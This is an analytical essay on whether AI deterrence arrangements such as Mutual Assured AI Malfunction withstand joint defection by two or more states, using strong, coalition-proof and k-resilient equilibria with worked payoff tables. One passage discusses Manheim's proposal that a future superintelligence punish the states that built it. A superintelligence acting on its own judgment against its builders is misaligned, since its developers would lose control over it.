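# Strong and coalition-proof equilibria as tests of whether AI deterrence can withstand joint defection

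## Why deterring each defector separately may not deter a group

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by threatening to leave them worse off if they do it. In AI policy, the act to be deterred is usually building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. The threat is usually to sabotage a rival's data centres by hacking or, as a last resort, bombing them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading states already deter one another in this way, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A restraint arrangement is any formal or tacit understanding among its members not to build a specified kind of AI, backed by threats against those who do.

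A threat that stops each member of such an arrangement from building alone may not stop two members from building together. Checking whether the United States, China or any other member would gain by building while everyone else holds off can therefore make the arrangement look safe when a pair would not be deterred.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has two standard tests for this weakness. Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959, and *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) introduced coalition-proof equilibrium. Both build on Nash equilibrium, an older and weaker test.

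### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

In a game, each player chooses from a set of strategies, the courses of action open to that player. The players' choices together determine an outcome, and each player's payoff is a number for how much that player values the outcome. A player's best reply is the strategy that gives that player the highest payoff, given what all the others are doing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain that if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. They also describe a Nash equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, because each party wants to keep it as long as the others do. The idea suits great powers, which have no court above them to enforce agreements. The political scientist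 Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, calls the Nash equilibrium the accepted standard of rational play.

A game can have several Nash equilibria. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

The definition of Nash equilibrium covers changes by one player only. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) based the theory on "the absence of coalitions", with each participant acting without collaborating or communicating with the others. His worked application was poker, where fair play forbids collusion. States, however, can talk through embassies and hotlines, and firms through lawyers and industry dinners. Bernheim and colleagues argue that when players can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements, the Nash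 condition is necessary for an agreement to be self-enforcing but not sufficient, because a group may find a joint deviation that suits all its members.

In a joint deviation, two or more players change strategy at the same time while the others keep theirs. A coalition is any group that might deviate together, from one player up to all of them.

### A threat sized for one

A threat deters by lowering the payoff from breaking the rule. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), the crime-policy scholar Mark Kleiman gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, and the fine for breaking it is $15. If Al expects Bob to obey, Al obeys too, because he would otherwise be certain to pay the $15 fine. But the enforcer can punish only one person per round, so if both break the rule, each has an even chance of being fined. The expected cost is then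 $7.50 each, less than the cost of obeying. Al is therefore better off doing whatever he expects Bob to do.

More generally, if a single fine F falls at random on one of k violators, each expects to pay F/k, which exceeds a compliance cost of c only when F is more than k times c. To deter Al and Bob together, the fine would have to exceed $20, or the enforcer would have to be able to impose two fines. Bond and Hagerty (2010), in *Preventing Crime Waves*, find a similar pattern in a more general model. When authorities fix their enforcement resources in advance and cannot expand them later, several equilibria arise naturally, including a crime wave.

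Kleiman also offers a simple remedy. The enforcer announces that if both break the rule, Al will be the one punished. Al then obeys, which leaves Bob certain to be punished if he breaks the rule, so Bob obeys too. This remedy can fail if the two can bargain. Breaking the rule together costs them $15 in total, against $20 for obeying, so Bob could pay Al $7 to join him. Al would then lose $8 and Bob $7, which is less than each would lose by obeying. Game theorists call a transfer like this a side payment.

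Al and Bob face an outside enforcer, but members of an AI restraint arrangement have to punish each other. This makes the shortage worse, because every member who defects adds a target and removes an enforcer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and says stability depends on each side having sufficient visibility and sabotage capability. How much is sufficient depends on how many projects a state might have to sabotage at once.

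Military planners have faced the same problem. In 1889 Britain adopted a "two-power standard", which required its fleet to be larger than the next two combined, according to the Churchill Archives Centre. Those were presumably the fleets of France and Russia at the time. In June 1890 Lord George Hamilton, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that the fleet would equal any two foreign navies in fighting power by 1894, according to Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*.

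The United States now faces a nuclear version of this problem. Congress set up the Strategic Posture Commission (2023) partly out of concern about whether the country could deter two nuclear peers. The Washington Examiner's *An urgent warning* reported the commission's conclusion that American nuclear forces must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. Preparing for two opponents is expensive. When the US military last prepared for two major wars, in the 1960s, the country spent nearly twice as large a share of its output on defence as it does now, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). These preparations were all against attack, which differs from stopping a research programme, but both require deciding how many opponents to plan for.

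### The three-power example

In the three-power example, powers A, B and C simultaneously choose Restrain or Build. Each power that chooses Restrain automatically strikes every power that chooses Build. A lone builder fails because the other two strike it, but if two build, the third cannot stop them. The powers are alike, so payoffs depend only on how many of them build.

| Powers that build | Each builder gets | Each restrainer gets |
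|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| One | 0 | w = 2 |
| Two | v = 4 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | – |

Each builder's payoff is v when exactly two build, and each restrainer's payoff is w when the strikes stop a lone builder.

The numbers are invented, but there are reasons for their order. Stopping a builder takes money and risks retaliation, so w is below 3. A power that restrains while two rivals succeed ends up at their mercy and gets 0. Universal building is worse for everyone than universal restraint because of three risks described in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026): a racing state may lose to its rival, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI.

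The payoff most open to dispute is the 4. Two powers building without the third could still lose control of what they build, and if A and B took that danger seriously enough, v would drop below 3 and they would have no reason to defect. Roussel and colleagues reach a related result for two states, in which each does better to pause once it expects enough harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. So the example fits powers that think they could probably control what they built.

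To find the Nash equilibria, check each row of the table for a power that would gain by switching alone.

- If none build, a power that switches to Build drops from 3 to 0. Nobody wants to move.
- If one builds, that power would rise from 0 to 3 by restraining.
- If two build, the power left out would rise from 0 to 1 by building.
- If all three build, a power that switches to Restrain drops from 1 to 0. Again nobody wants to move.

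All-restrain and all-build are therefore the only Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning those where no power leaves its choice to chance. If the powers can randomise, there is one more. If each rival builds independently with probability p, the average payoff is 8p(1 − p) + p² from building and 3(1 − p)² + 4p(1 − p) from restraining. The additional equilibrium is where these are equal, at a p of about 0.39. This is also the most suspicion the arrangement can withstand, because a power that thinks each rival is more than 39 per cent likely to build does better by building too.

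So restraint withstands any single defection, since a lone defector loses 3. But if A and B switch together, each goes from 3 to 4, while C falls from 3 to 0. The same is true of any other pair. C still strikes as promised, but without B's strike alongside it, C's strike is too weak to deter the pair.

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, makes the point with a simpler game. Any number of players each pick 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, everyone gets nothing. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, yet any two players can do better by both switching to 1. Halpern calls an equilibrium k-resilient if it withstands deviations by coalitions of up to k players, so all-restrain in the three-power example is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing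 Robust and Resilient Mediators*, think it is often reasonable to consider only coalitions up to a certain size because large ones are hard to coordinate, but a pair is the smallest coalition with more than one member.

Joint deviations can be beneficial. If all three powers are building, a joint switch to Restrain raises each power's payoff from 1 to 3, which is roughly what a successful treaty would do.

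A model with only two states cannot show restraint failing in this way. In Trust, one of the situations Roussel and colleagues describe, mutual pause and mutual race are both stable, and both states prefer the pause. Each state could defect jointly only with the other, and racing together would leave both worse off. The paper defends the two-player assumption on the grounds that few places have the computing infrastructure and talent for superintelligence. That may well be right about who could build it, but the assumption excludes any case in which two states defect against a third.

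### What the example takes for granted

Strikes in the three-power example are automatic, but in reality somebody has to decide to strike after deterrence has already failed. Zagare (2023) objects that classical deterrence theory treats players as rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring others. He cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect us to be "vindictive and irrational" if we are attacked. The payoff table has no entry for letting A go ahead, so it cannot show whether B and C would want to strike A. Assuming automatic strikes favors deterrence because it removes any doubt about the threat, yet the threat still fails against the pair.

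Joint defection can occur without any agreement when the powers move in sequence. Suppose A chooses first, then B, then C, each seeing the earlier choices, and the strikes come only at the end. If exactly one power has built by the time C chooses, C gets 4 by building and 2 by restraining, so C builds. B can predict this. If A has restrained, B builds, C follows, and A gets 0. If A has built, C will build whatever B does, so B also builds, getting 1 instead of 0. A therefore chooses between 0 and 1, and builds. Kleiman's Al reasons in much the same way when moving first, breaking the rule in the knowledge that Bob will follow. If the strikes landed before a second power could join the first, restraint would survive, so the speed of enforcement may matter as much as its force.

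The powers are also equal, so every pair is dangerous. If A could stop B and C by itself, they would gain nothing by building together, and only a pair that included A would be a threat. Unequal partners might also divide the gains unequally. A junior partner who expected less than 3 from building would rather restrain, unless the senior partner made up the difference.

### Which deviations should count

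Views differ on which deviations a restraint arrangement must withstand before anyone should rely on it. One view is that deterring lone defectors is enough, which would make all-restrain safe in the three-power example. Strong equilibrium requires that no coalition of any size have a deviation that benefits all its members. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider this too strict, since some of the deviators may have reason to abandon the joint deviation. Coalition-proof equilibrium therefore counts only self-enforcing deviations, those that no smaller group of the deviators would credibly break. Under farsighted stability, whether a deviation is worthwhile depends on where everyone's later moves will lead. In the three-power example, the question is whether A and B would still build if they expected C to build in reply, which would leave all three with 1.

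## The view that deterring single defectors is enough

The simplest policy is to plan for one defector at a time. A lone defector needs no help, whereas partners have to find one another, agree terms, hide the plan and trust one another not to report it or back out. Secrecy also gets harder as the group grows. If each participant has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the plan, it stays secret 90 per cent of the time with one participant, 81 per cent with two and 59 per cent with five. Close allies do trust one another, but a planner can count them as one player and treat their joint defection as a single defection.

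Secrecy probably matters less for AI than that calculation suggests. A leading AI project already involves many people and very large buildings, so bringing in a second government may not make the project much easier to spot. Exposure also helps only if somebody can act on it. In the three-power example, C can know exactly what A and B are doing and still be too weak to stop them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

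The standard case in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a lone defector. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the AI, everyone's survival is in danger, and if it keeps control, everyone else is at its mercy. Either way, the watching state has reason to wreck the project first, and a rival that expects this has less reason to start.

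The trigger is a "destabilizing" AI project, one that could upset the balance of power. The main example is an intelligence recursion, which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI only assists people. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

The response escalates from covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, through overt cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, to hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests the proposal against the conditions for successful deterrence and gives two reasons for escalating step by step: the target gets a chance to back down, and the attacker may not know in advance which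 step will work. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds grimmer steps, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent.

MAIM does not depend on there being only two states. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the original paper speaks of rival countries in general, and Delaney's review applies the logic to any pair of rivals. But the act MAIM aims to deter is one state's bid for dominance. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents MAIM to general readers, expresses the hope that the threat of sabotage will deter states from "pursuing unilateral power altogether". This is a forecast of how states will behave, with advice on keeping the standoff stable, rather than a theorem about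 equilibrium. It leaves open whether the same threat would stop two states that made their bid together. Outsiders would have the same motive to sabotage a joint project, since it would endanger them just as much, but it is unclear whether they would be able to.

### How reliable sabotage has to be

If any one state could reliably wreck every AI project in the world, defectors would gain nothing by finding partners, and the single-defector test would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently very vulnerable. Data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

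A small calculation gives a rough idea of how reliable sabotage must be. Suppose there are three powers, and each power outside a project has the same chance s of stopping it, independently of the others. A lone builder faces two saboteurs and succeeds with probability (1 − s)², while two powers building together face only one and succeed with probability 1 − s. Suppose also that success is worth G in total, split equally between partners, that failure is worth 0, and that restraint is worth 3 to each power, as in the three-power example. The threat of sabotage then deters a lone builder if (1 − s)²G is less than 3, and a pair if (1 − s)G/2 is less than 3.

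| Value of success, G | s needed to deter one builder | s needed to deter a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 40% |
| 20 | 61% | 70% |
| 50 | 76% | 88% |

When G is 10, sabotage that deters a lone builder also deters the pair, because the partners lose more by sharing the prize than they gain by facing one fewer saboteur. The two thresholds meet when G is 12, four times the value of restraint. Above that, the pair is harder to deter. The single-defector test is therefore enough when the prize is fairly modest, but people who worry about superintelligence do not usually describe the prize that way. MIRI reads the original proposal as weighing permanent global dominance against subjugation or destruction. Partners might also lose less than half of the prize by sharing, since each could run its own copy of the same AI, although each dominant power would still have to worry about the other.

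The critics mostly think s is low. MIRI argues that developers whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version, so sabotage only delays them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for the research organisation RAND, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney's review gives two reasons why s might be higher: computing power is still highly concentrated, and a state that merely claimed to have planted malicious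 code might make its rival afraid to use its own AI.

A state that is able to strike may also be unwilling to. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A joint project would presumably make states even less willing to strike, because an attacker would risk retaliation from both partners.

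RAND's first response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), raised a more basic problem by arguing that a state that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the three-power example, a lone builder's payoff falls from 3 to 0. If RAND's argument is right, it would barely fall, and restraint would fail even the single-defector test. MIRI concludes that an effective threat would probably have to go beyond the AI project and punish the state itself, which is far more likely to end in war.

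Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and threats aimed specifically at recursion might push it towards less dangerous methods. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it does less to support a restraint arrangement, which needs its members not to build at all. Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25 per cent chance of delaying American AI by six months or more. This is the product of a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60 per cent chance that it would then sabotage effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

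Hardening would lower s over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, favours deterrence over racing but warns that if better surveillance and security defeated covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Some of the proposals from 2026 would harden AI systems deliberately. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their data centres so that neither can gain from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller, also proposes resilience, modelled on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that American policymakers could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing other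 governments that they would not use powerful AI against them. These plans may be good ways to avoid a war, but they are meant for a world in which AI development continues, and they would weaken any arrangement that relies on sabotage to prevent it, whether against one builder or two.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained. The agreement would instruct any future superintelligence on how to remedy the defection that created it. Because the superintelligence would punish the defectors, punishment would no longer depend on how many states had stayed loyal, and two states defecting together would be no safer than one defecting alone. But the defectors' own AI would have to act against them, and they would have a strong reason to build one that did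 not.

### Red lines and attribution

A threat also needs a red line, a recognisable point at which the response begins. MIRI argues that recursion makes a poor one because it comes very late and states could approach it by "salami slicing", taking steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents' role in AI engineering may already show the early stages of AI speeding up its own development, and nobody has responded with a military strike. MIRI also finds the strategy circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat.

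Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works with vague red lines. No state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although the United States has never specified exactly how it would respond. They also think that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act.

Partners make the red-line problem harder because they can divide the small steps between them. If one country assembles the chips while another develops the automated AI researchers, neither may do anything that would provoke an attack until they combine the two. Deterring them then depends heavily on what outsiders can see. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja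 accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be just as dangerous in a race without MAIM.

Attribution is a smaller problem. Wildeford and Delaney list it as one way MAIM is weaker than nuclear deterrence, where a victim knows whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works by disabling projects in advance, so the risk of sabotage can deter a builder even if it never learns who the saboteur was. This seems right, and anonymous sabotage might work better against a joint project, since each partner could suspect the other.

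### Merging allies into blocs

Most of this debate is about two players. MIRI takes them to be the governments of the United States and China, and excludes cases in which a third party does the deterring. Mazarr and Rendall and colleagues also write mainly about those two countries.

Among n players there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible coalitions of two or more, which is 4 with three players, 26 with five and 1,013 with ten. Two blocs can form only one, the pair itself, and if both prefer mutual restraint to a race, joint defection no longer seems to be a concern.

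Merging A and B in the three-power example turns their joint deviation into a deviation by a single player. The bloc now decides for both members, and if both build while C restrains, their combined payoff rises from 6 to 8, so universal restraint is no longer a Nash equilibrium. Merging allies is therefore a legitimate way to bring their joint plans under the single-defector test, provided the modeller also merges their capabilities. Each bloc must be able to stop everything the other bloc's members could build together. A modeller who treats the United States and its allies as one player must check whether China could disable the allies' data centres as well as American ones.

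Merging can also change which game the blocs are playing. In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, the outcome depends heavily on the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and the size of the economy. Both sides are most likely to race when they are nearly level, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage. With a wider gap, the leader may pause for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to overtake it, a situation they call Subversion. Reclassifying a few allies changes the gap and may change the prediction, even though nothing in the world has changed.

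### Splits within blocs, and firms

A model that treats A and B as a single bloc cannot represent a deal between B and C, or A and B wanting different things, as real allies often do. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned if it began a recursion, because loss of control would threaten them too. A worried ally might refuse to take part or quietly help the other side, in which case a two-bloc model would have counted that ally's spies and data centres on the wrong side.

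Treating Russia and China as one player would raise a similar difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals or stealing their models. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, since it cannot otherwise compete. China might reasonably expect to catch up by copying. A modeller who merges the two must choose whose preferences the bloc will have, and that choice could determine whether the bloc attacks.

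Governments are not single players either. Delaney treats the United States as one decision-maker but acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI there. A company's owners could collect much of the profit from a successful project, while the whole country would suffer the retaliation. A threat that deters the American government therefore deters an American company only if the government is willing and able to restrain it. MIRI doubts that it would be willing, because a government afraid of losing the race may let its companies continue. Delaney expects the American government to take more control if China starts sabotaging data centres, which is plausible, but deterrence would already have failed by then.

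Delaney thinks the assumption of a single decision-maker is somewhat more accurate for China. One reader of the review disagreed, describing China's leaders as ageing party officials who depend on advice from technology executives, who can always tell them that China is only slightly behind. If that reader is right, the gap between firms and government would matter differently in China, because leaders who believed the executives would see little reason to strike an American project.

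## Strong equilibrium and the demand that restraint withstand every coalition

Merging allies into blocs requires guessing who trusts whom, and a wrong guess can overlook a pair that might defect together. A stricter test assumes that any group might act together and requires restraint to withstand all of them. Robert Aumann set out this requirement in 1959, in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*, and called a set of strategies that meets it a strong equilibrium.

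The case for such a demanding test is that if a joint defection produced a superintelligence nobody could control, there would be no chance to repair the arrangement. Even unlikely coalitions therefore matter, and there can be many of them. If each of the 26 possible coalitions of two or more among five powers had an independent 1 per cent chance of forming and succeeding within a decade, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 23 per cent. Real coalitions overlap, so their chances are not independent, but a planner who dismisses them one at a time could still badly underestimate the total risk.

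Passing a strict test also settles more, because if restraint withstands every coalition, nobody has to argue about which coalitions are realistic. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) design protocols for networks of computers. They chose a stronger condition than earlier ones because they wanted to prove what was possible.

### Aumann's definition

*Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) restates the definition in words. No coalition can change its members' strategies and raise all their payoffs while the remaining players keep theirs. In symbols, let uᵢ(s) be player i's payoff when the players use the strategies s. Then s is a strong equilibrium if there is no coalition C, and no s′ that differs from s only in the strategies of C's members, such that uᵢ(s′) > uᵢ(s) for every i in C.

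*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) gives an equivalent form of the condition, in which every joint deviation leaves at least one of the deviators no better off. The condition is therefore a little less demanding than it first sounds, since an arrangement can prevent a coalition of five by making just one of the five unwilling to join.

A coalition can be a single player, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. A coalition can also include all the players, so a strong equilibrium is weakly Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make every player better off. If one did, all the players would move to it together.

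Strong equilibrium requires only these two properties when there are two players, because the only coalitions are each player alone and the pair. They are not enough for three players, as the three-power example shows when v is 4. All-restrain is then a Nash equilibrium and no other outcome is better for all three powers, but any two of them gain by building together.

With n players, there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions to check, counting single players as coalitions, which is 7 for three players and 1,023 for ten. If each player has only two options, each coalition has exactly one joint deviation in which every member changes course. More options allow more deviations, so three powers choosing among ten levels of AI development would have 999 possible deviations from any given outcome.

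### Which deviators have to gain

Under Aumann's definition, a deviation counts only if every member of the coalition gains. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) compares this definition with several variants. In a strictly strong equilibrium, no coalition can make one of its members better off without making another worse off. In a sum-strong equilibrium, no coalition can increase its members' total payoff. Abraham and colleagues set a still stricter condition, that no member of a deviating coalition can gain, even at the other members' expense.

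The differences matter when partners are unequal. Suppose A and B each get 3 from restraint and are considering building together. The table shows whether restraint withstands their deviation for various divisions of the gains.

| A gets | B gets | Strong | Strictly strong | Sum-strong | No member gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
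| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If joint defection gives A 6 and B 2, B would refuse to take part, so Aumann's condition holds. But A could pay B 1.5, leaving them with 4.5 and 3.5, and both would gain. So the sum-strong version is the safer test for states that can trade money, chips or security guarantees, unless the payoffs already include whatever the partners would pay each other.

In the last row, B loses more from the deviation than A gains, so no payment could make it worthwhile for both. A would have to force B to take part. Abraham and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they point out that one player may control a coalition by hijacking other computers on a network or threatening their owners. A great power with a dependent ally might be in a similar position. Abraham and colleagues add that in a more detailed model, whose payoffs included the threats and side payments,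 everyone in the coalition would gain. So the choice between definitions is partly a choice about how much to include in the payoffs.

### The three-power example at v = 4 and v = 2.5

When v is 4, all-restrain is not a strong equilibrium because two powers can gain by switching to Build together. All-build fails too, because if A and B both switch to Restrain, they can stop C together, and each one's payoff rises from 1 to 2. The randomised equilibrium gives each power only about 2.06, so all three would gain by agreeing to restrain. These are the only Nash equilibria, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

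Now suppose that v is 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. Starting from all-restrain, there are seven coalitions to check.

| Coalition that switches to Build | Number of such coalitions | Each member's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One power | 3 | falls from 3 to 0 |
| Two powers | 3 | falls from 3 to 2.5 |
| All three | 1 | falls from 3 to 1 |

Every deviation makes every deviator worse off. Randomising cannot help them either, because no payoff in the game is now higher than 3. All-restrain is therefore a strong equilibrium, and it also satisfies the stricter variants.

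No other outcome is a strong equilibrium. There are only two other Nash equilibria. In one, every power builds, and two powers could still gain by restraining together. In the other, each power randomises, now building about 57 per cent of the time, and receives a payoff of only about 1.55.

The same reasoning works for any v up to 3. At 3 a pair breaks even, and above 3 it gains. Whether restraint passes therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the powers think building is. Suppose two builders each get a prize worth V if they keep control of their AI and nothing if they lose control. If V is 4, a 25 per cent chance of losing control brings v down to 3, but if V is 30, the chance has to be 90 per cent.

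A lower v also raises the level of suspicion that restraint can withstand from 39 to 57 per cent, but a strong equilibrium can still collapse if the powers are suspicious enough of one another.

### Games in which nothing passes

The usual objection to strong equilibrium is that many games do not have one. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the version Liu and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0.

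The game has no strong equilibrium. A player who is cooperating always gains by defecting, going from 0.6 to 1 if the other cooperates and from 0 to 0.2 if the other defects. That rules out every outcome except mutual defection. But mutual defection isn't a strong equilibrium either, because both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. Liu and colleagues show that the result holds even if a mediator can coordinate the players' choices.

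If an AI race between two powers has this structure, racing fails the test because both powers would gain by stopping together. Stopping also fails, since each would gain by starting again, so the test can't be used to predict what they will do. Moreno and Wooders would fault the test for ruling out racing on the basis of an agreement to stop that neither side would keep.

This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour, but a smaller one for checking whether restraint is safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint fails even against a lone defector. Racing is unstable too, but that does not make restraint any safer.

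Some games do have strong equilibria. In congestion games, players choose among resources such as roads, and the payoff from using a resource depends on how many others use it. According to Liu and colleagues, Holzman and Law-Yone in 1997 and Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz in 2006 found efficient ways to compute strong equilibria in such games under certain conditions. Suppose four drivers choose between two identical roads, and the journey takes as many minutes as there are cars on the road. Two cars on each road is a strong equilibrium. A driver can improve on two minutes only by having a road alone, which leaves the other three with a three-minute journey, so no group can switch roads in a way that benefits all its members.

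In the three-power example, a second builder makes building far more attractive, raising the first builder's payoff from 0 to 4, whereas crowding makes a road less attractive. Joint defection is dangerous because defectors help one another, so results about crowded roads offer little reassurance about AI.

### Ignoring small gains

A game without a strong equilibrium may still have an outcome close to one. Rahn and Schäfer (2015), as described by Liu and colleagues, look for equilibria in which no coalition of limited size can multiply every member's payoff by at least a given factor. They studied networks in which players want to match their neighbours' choices, and found that such an equilibrium exists when the factor is at least 2. All-restrain at v = 4 would pass at that factor, since a pair can raise its payoffs by only a third.

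Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, think it reasonable to overlook small gains from breaking the rules when breaking them takes some effort, such as installing new software that may have bugs. The gain from dominating the world is unlikely ever to look small enough to overlook.

Liu and colleagues propose a substitute that always exists. Their solution is the plan that minimizes the largest average gain any coalition can get by deviating. The plan can be a lottery in which a mediator tells each player what to do. A coalition must choose its deviation before the draw.

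In the three-power example at v = 4, the largest average gain a coalition can get by deviating from all-restrain is 1, which a pair gets by building. A lottery can reduce this gain. Half the time all three powers restrain, and half the time two powers drawn at random build, which gives each power an expected payoff of 2.83. Two powers that build regardless of the draw expect 3 each, because the third power will also be building one time in three. All three would also get 3 each by agreeing to restrain. So no coalition gains more than about 0.17 per member, and no other plan does better by this measure. But two powers would be building superintelligence half the time, so a plan can be terrible even if it leaves everyone with little reason to deviate.

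### Limiting the size of the coalition

Another way to relax the test is to require only k-resilience, which ignores coalitions of more than k players. Abraham and colleagues introduced it with their strict rule that no member may gain from a deviation. Halpern's later version, which the three-power example follows, counts a deviation only if every member gains.

Planners can set a target for k. Suppose there are ten powers, and any four of them could stop every AI project the others were running. Restraint would then withstand up to six defectors, because four enforcers would remain, but it could fail against seven. If the powers added enough enforcement capacity that any three could do the job, the limit would rise to seven. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, k lets a government compare the cost of extra capacity with the likelihood of a larger coalition.

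The payoffs in the test must also reflect what a coalition's members can achieve by communicating. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* argues that it is unreasonable to call an equilibrium resilient if communication among the deviators would destroy it. If two powers could build much faster by pooling their research, v has to include that advantage.

Careful design can sometimes achieve high values of k. Abraham and colleagues study secret sharing, in which n people each hold a piece of a secret and any m of them can reconstruct it. Each person wants to learn the secret and may also want to keep it from the others, which gives them a reason to withhold their piece at the last moment. In their protocol, people exchange pieces over several rounds. Each round contains the real secret with probability α and a dummy otherwise, and nobody can tell which until the pieces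 are put together. If anyone withholds a piece, the exchange ends permanently.

Cheating is therefore a gamble. Suppose a player gets 3 if everyone learns the secret, 0 if nobody does, and 4 if only that player and a few others learn it. Cheating yields 4 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so honesty is at least as good when α is no more than 3/4. If being one of the few who learn the secret were worth 30 instead of 4, α would have to be at most 1/10, and the exchange would take at least ten rounds on average. The protocol resists every coalition of fewer than m people.

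It works because a coalition of that size cannot reconstruct the secret without the others. AI arrangements generally lack this protection. In the three-power example, two powers need nothing from the third to build.

### Players who act unpredictably

Resilience assumes that players deviate only to gain something, but people do not always behave that way. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern give the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network on which sharing brought users legal risk and no obvious benefit. As one might expect, almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 per cent of sharing computers provided nearly half of all responses. In an AI arrangement, a government might act unpredictably because it had badly misjudged its chances or lost control of its own laboratories.

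Abraham and colleagues extend their results to allow for up to t players whose preferences are unknown. An equilibrium is t-immune if nothing that t players do can make the others worse off. Resilience does not guarantee this. In an example from Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, each member of a bargaining group gets 2 if they all stay. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays after somebody has left gets 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, since 2 is the most anyone can get, but one irrational departure leaves everyone who stays with nothing.

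*Gamu Blue* (2024) describes a (k, t)-robust equilibrium as one that is secure against both up to t players who behave arbitrarily and any single rational coalition of up to k players. The rational players must have no reason to deviate even if they know which players will behave arbitrarily and what those players will do.

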